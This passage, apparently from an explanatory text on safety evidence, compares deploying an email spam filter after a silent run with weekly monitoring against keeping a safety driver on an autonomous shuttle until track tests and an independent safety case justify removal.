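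| Monitoring | Weekly check of the folder | Review of every near miss and every update |
| Withdrawal | 12 or more good messages blocked in a week | Any injury or missed pedestrian, until engineers find the cause |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the filter would block about five of the company's 5,000 good messages in a working week. The weekly count would reach 12 by chance only about once in 180 weeks. If the error rate tripled, the weekly check would detect this in the first week about 80% of the time. The company can install the filter after a successful silent run, because its remaining mistakes do little harm and the company will notice if they become more frequent.

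The town that wants the shuttle can't wait for the crash count to establish whether it is safe enough. One shuttle would have to drive almost 800,000 miles without an injury, or about 22 years of daily service, to show with 95% confidence that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. The recordings also can't show how the shuttle behaves after its own mistakes. The town should keep the safety driver on board until track tests, near-miss records and an independently reviewed safety case justify removing the driver.
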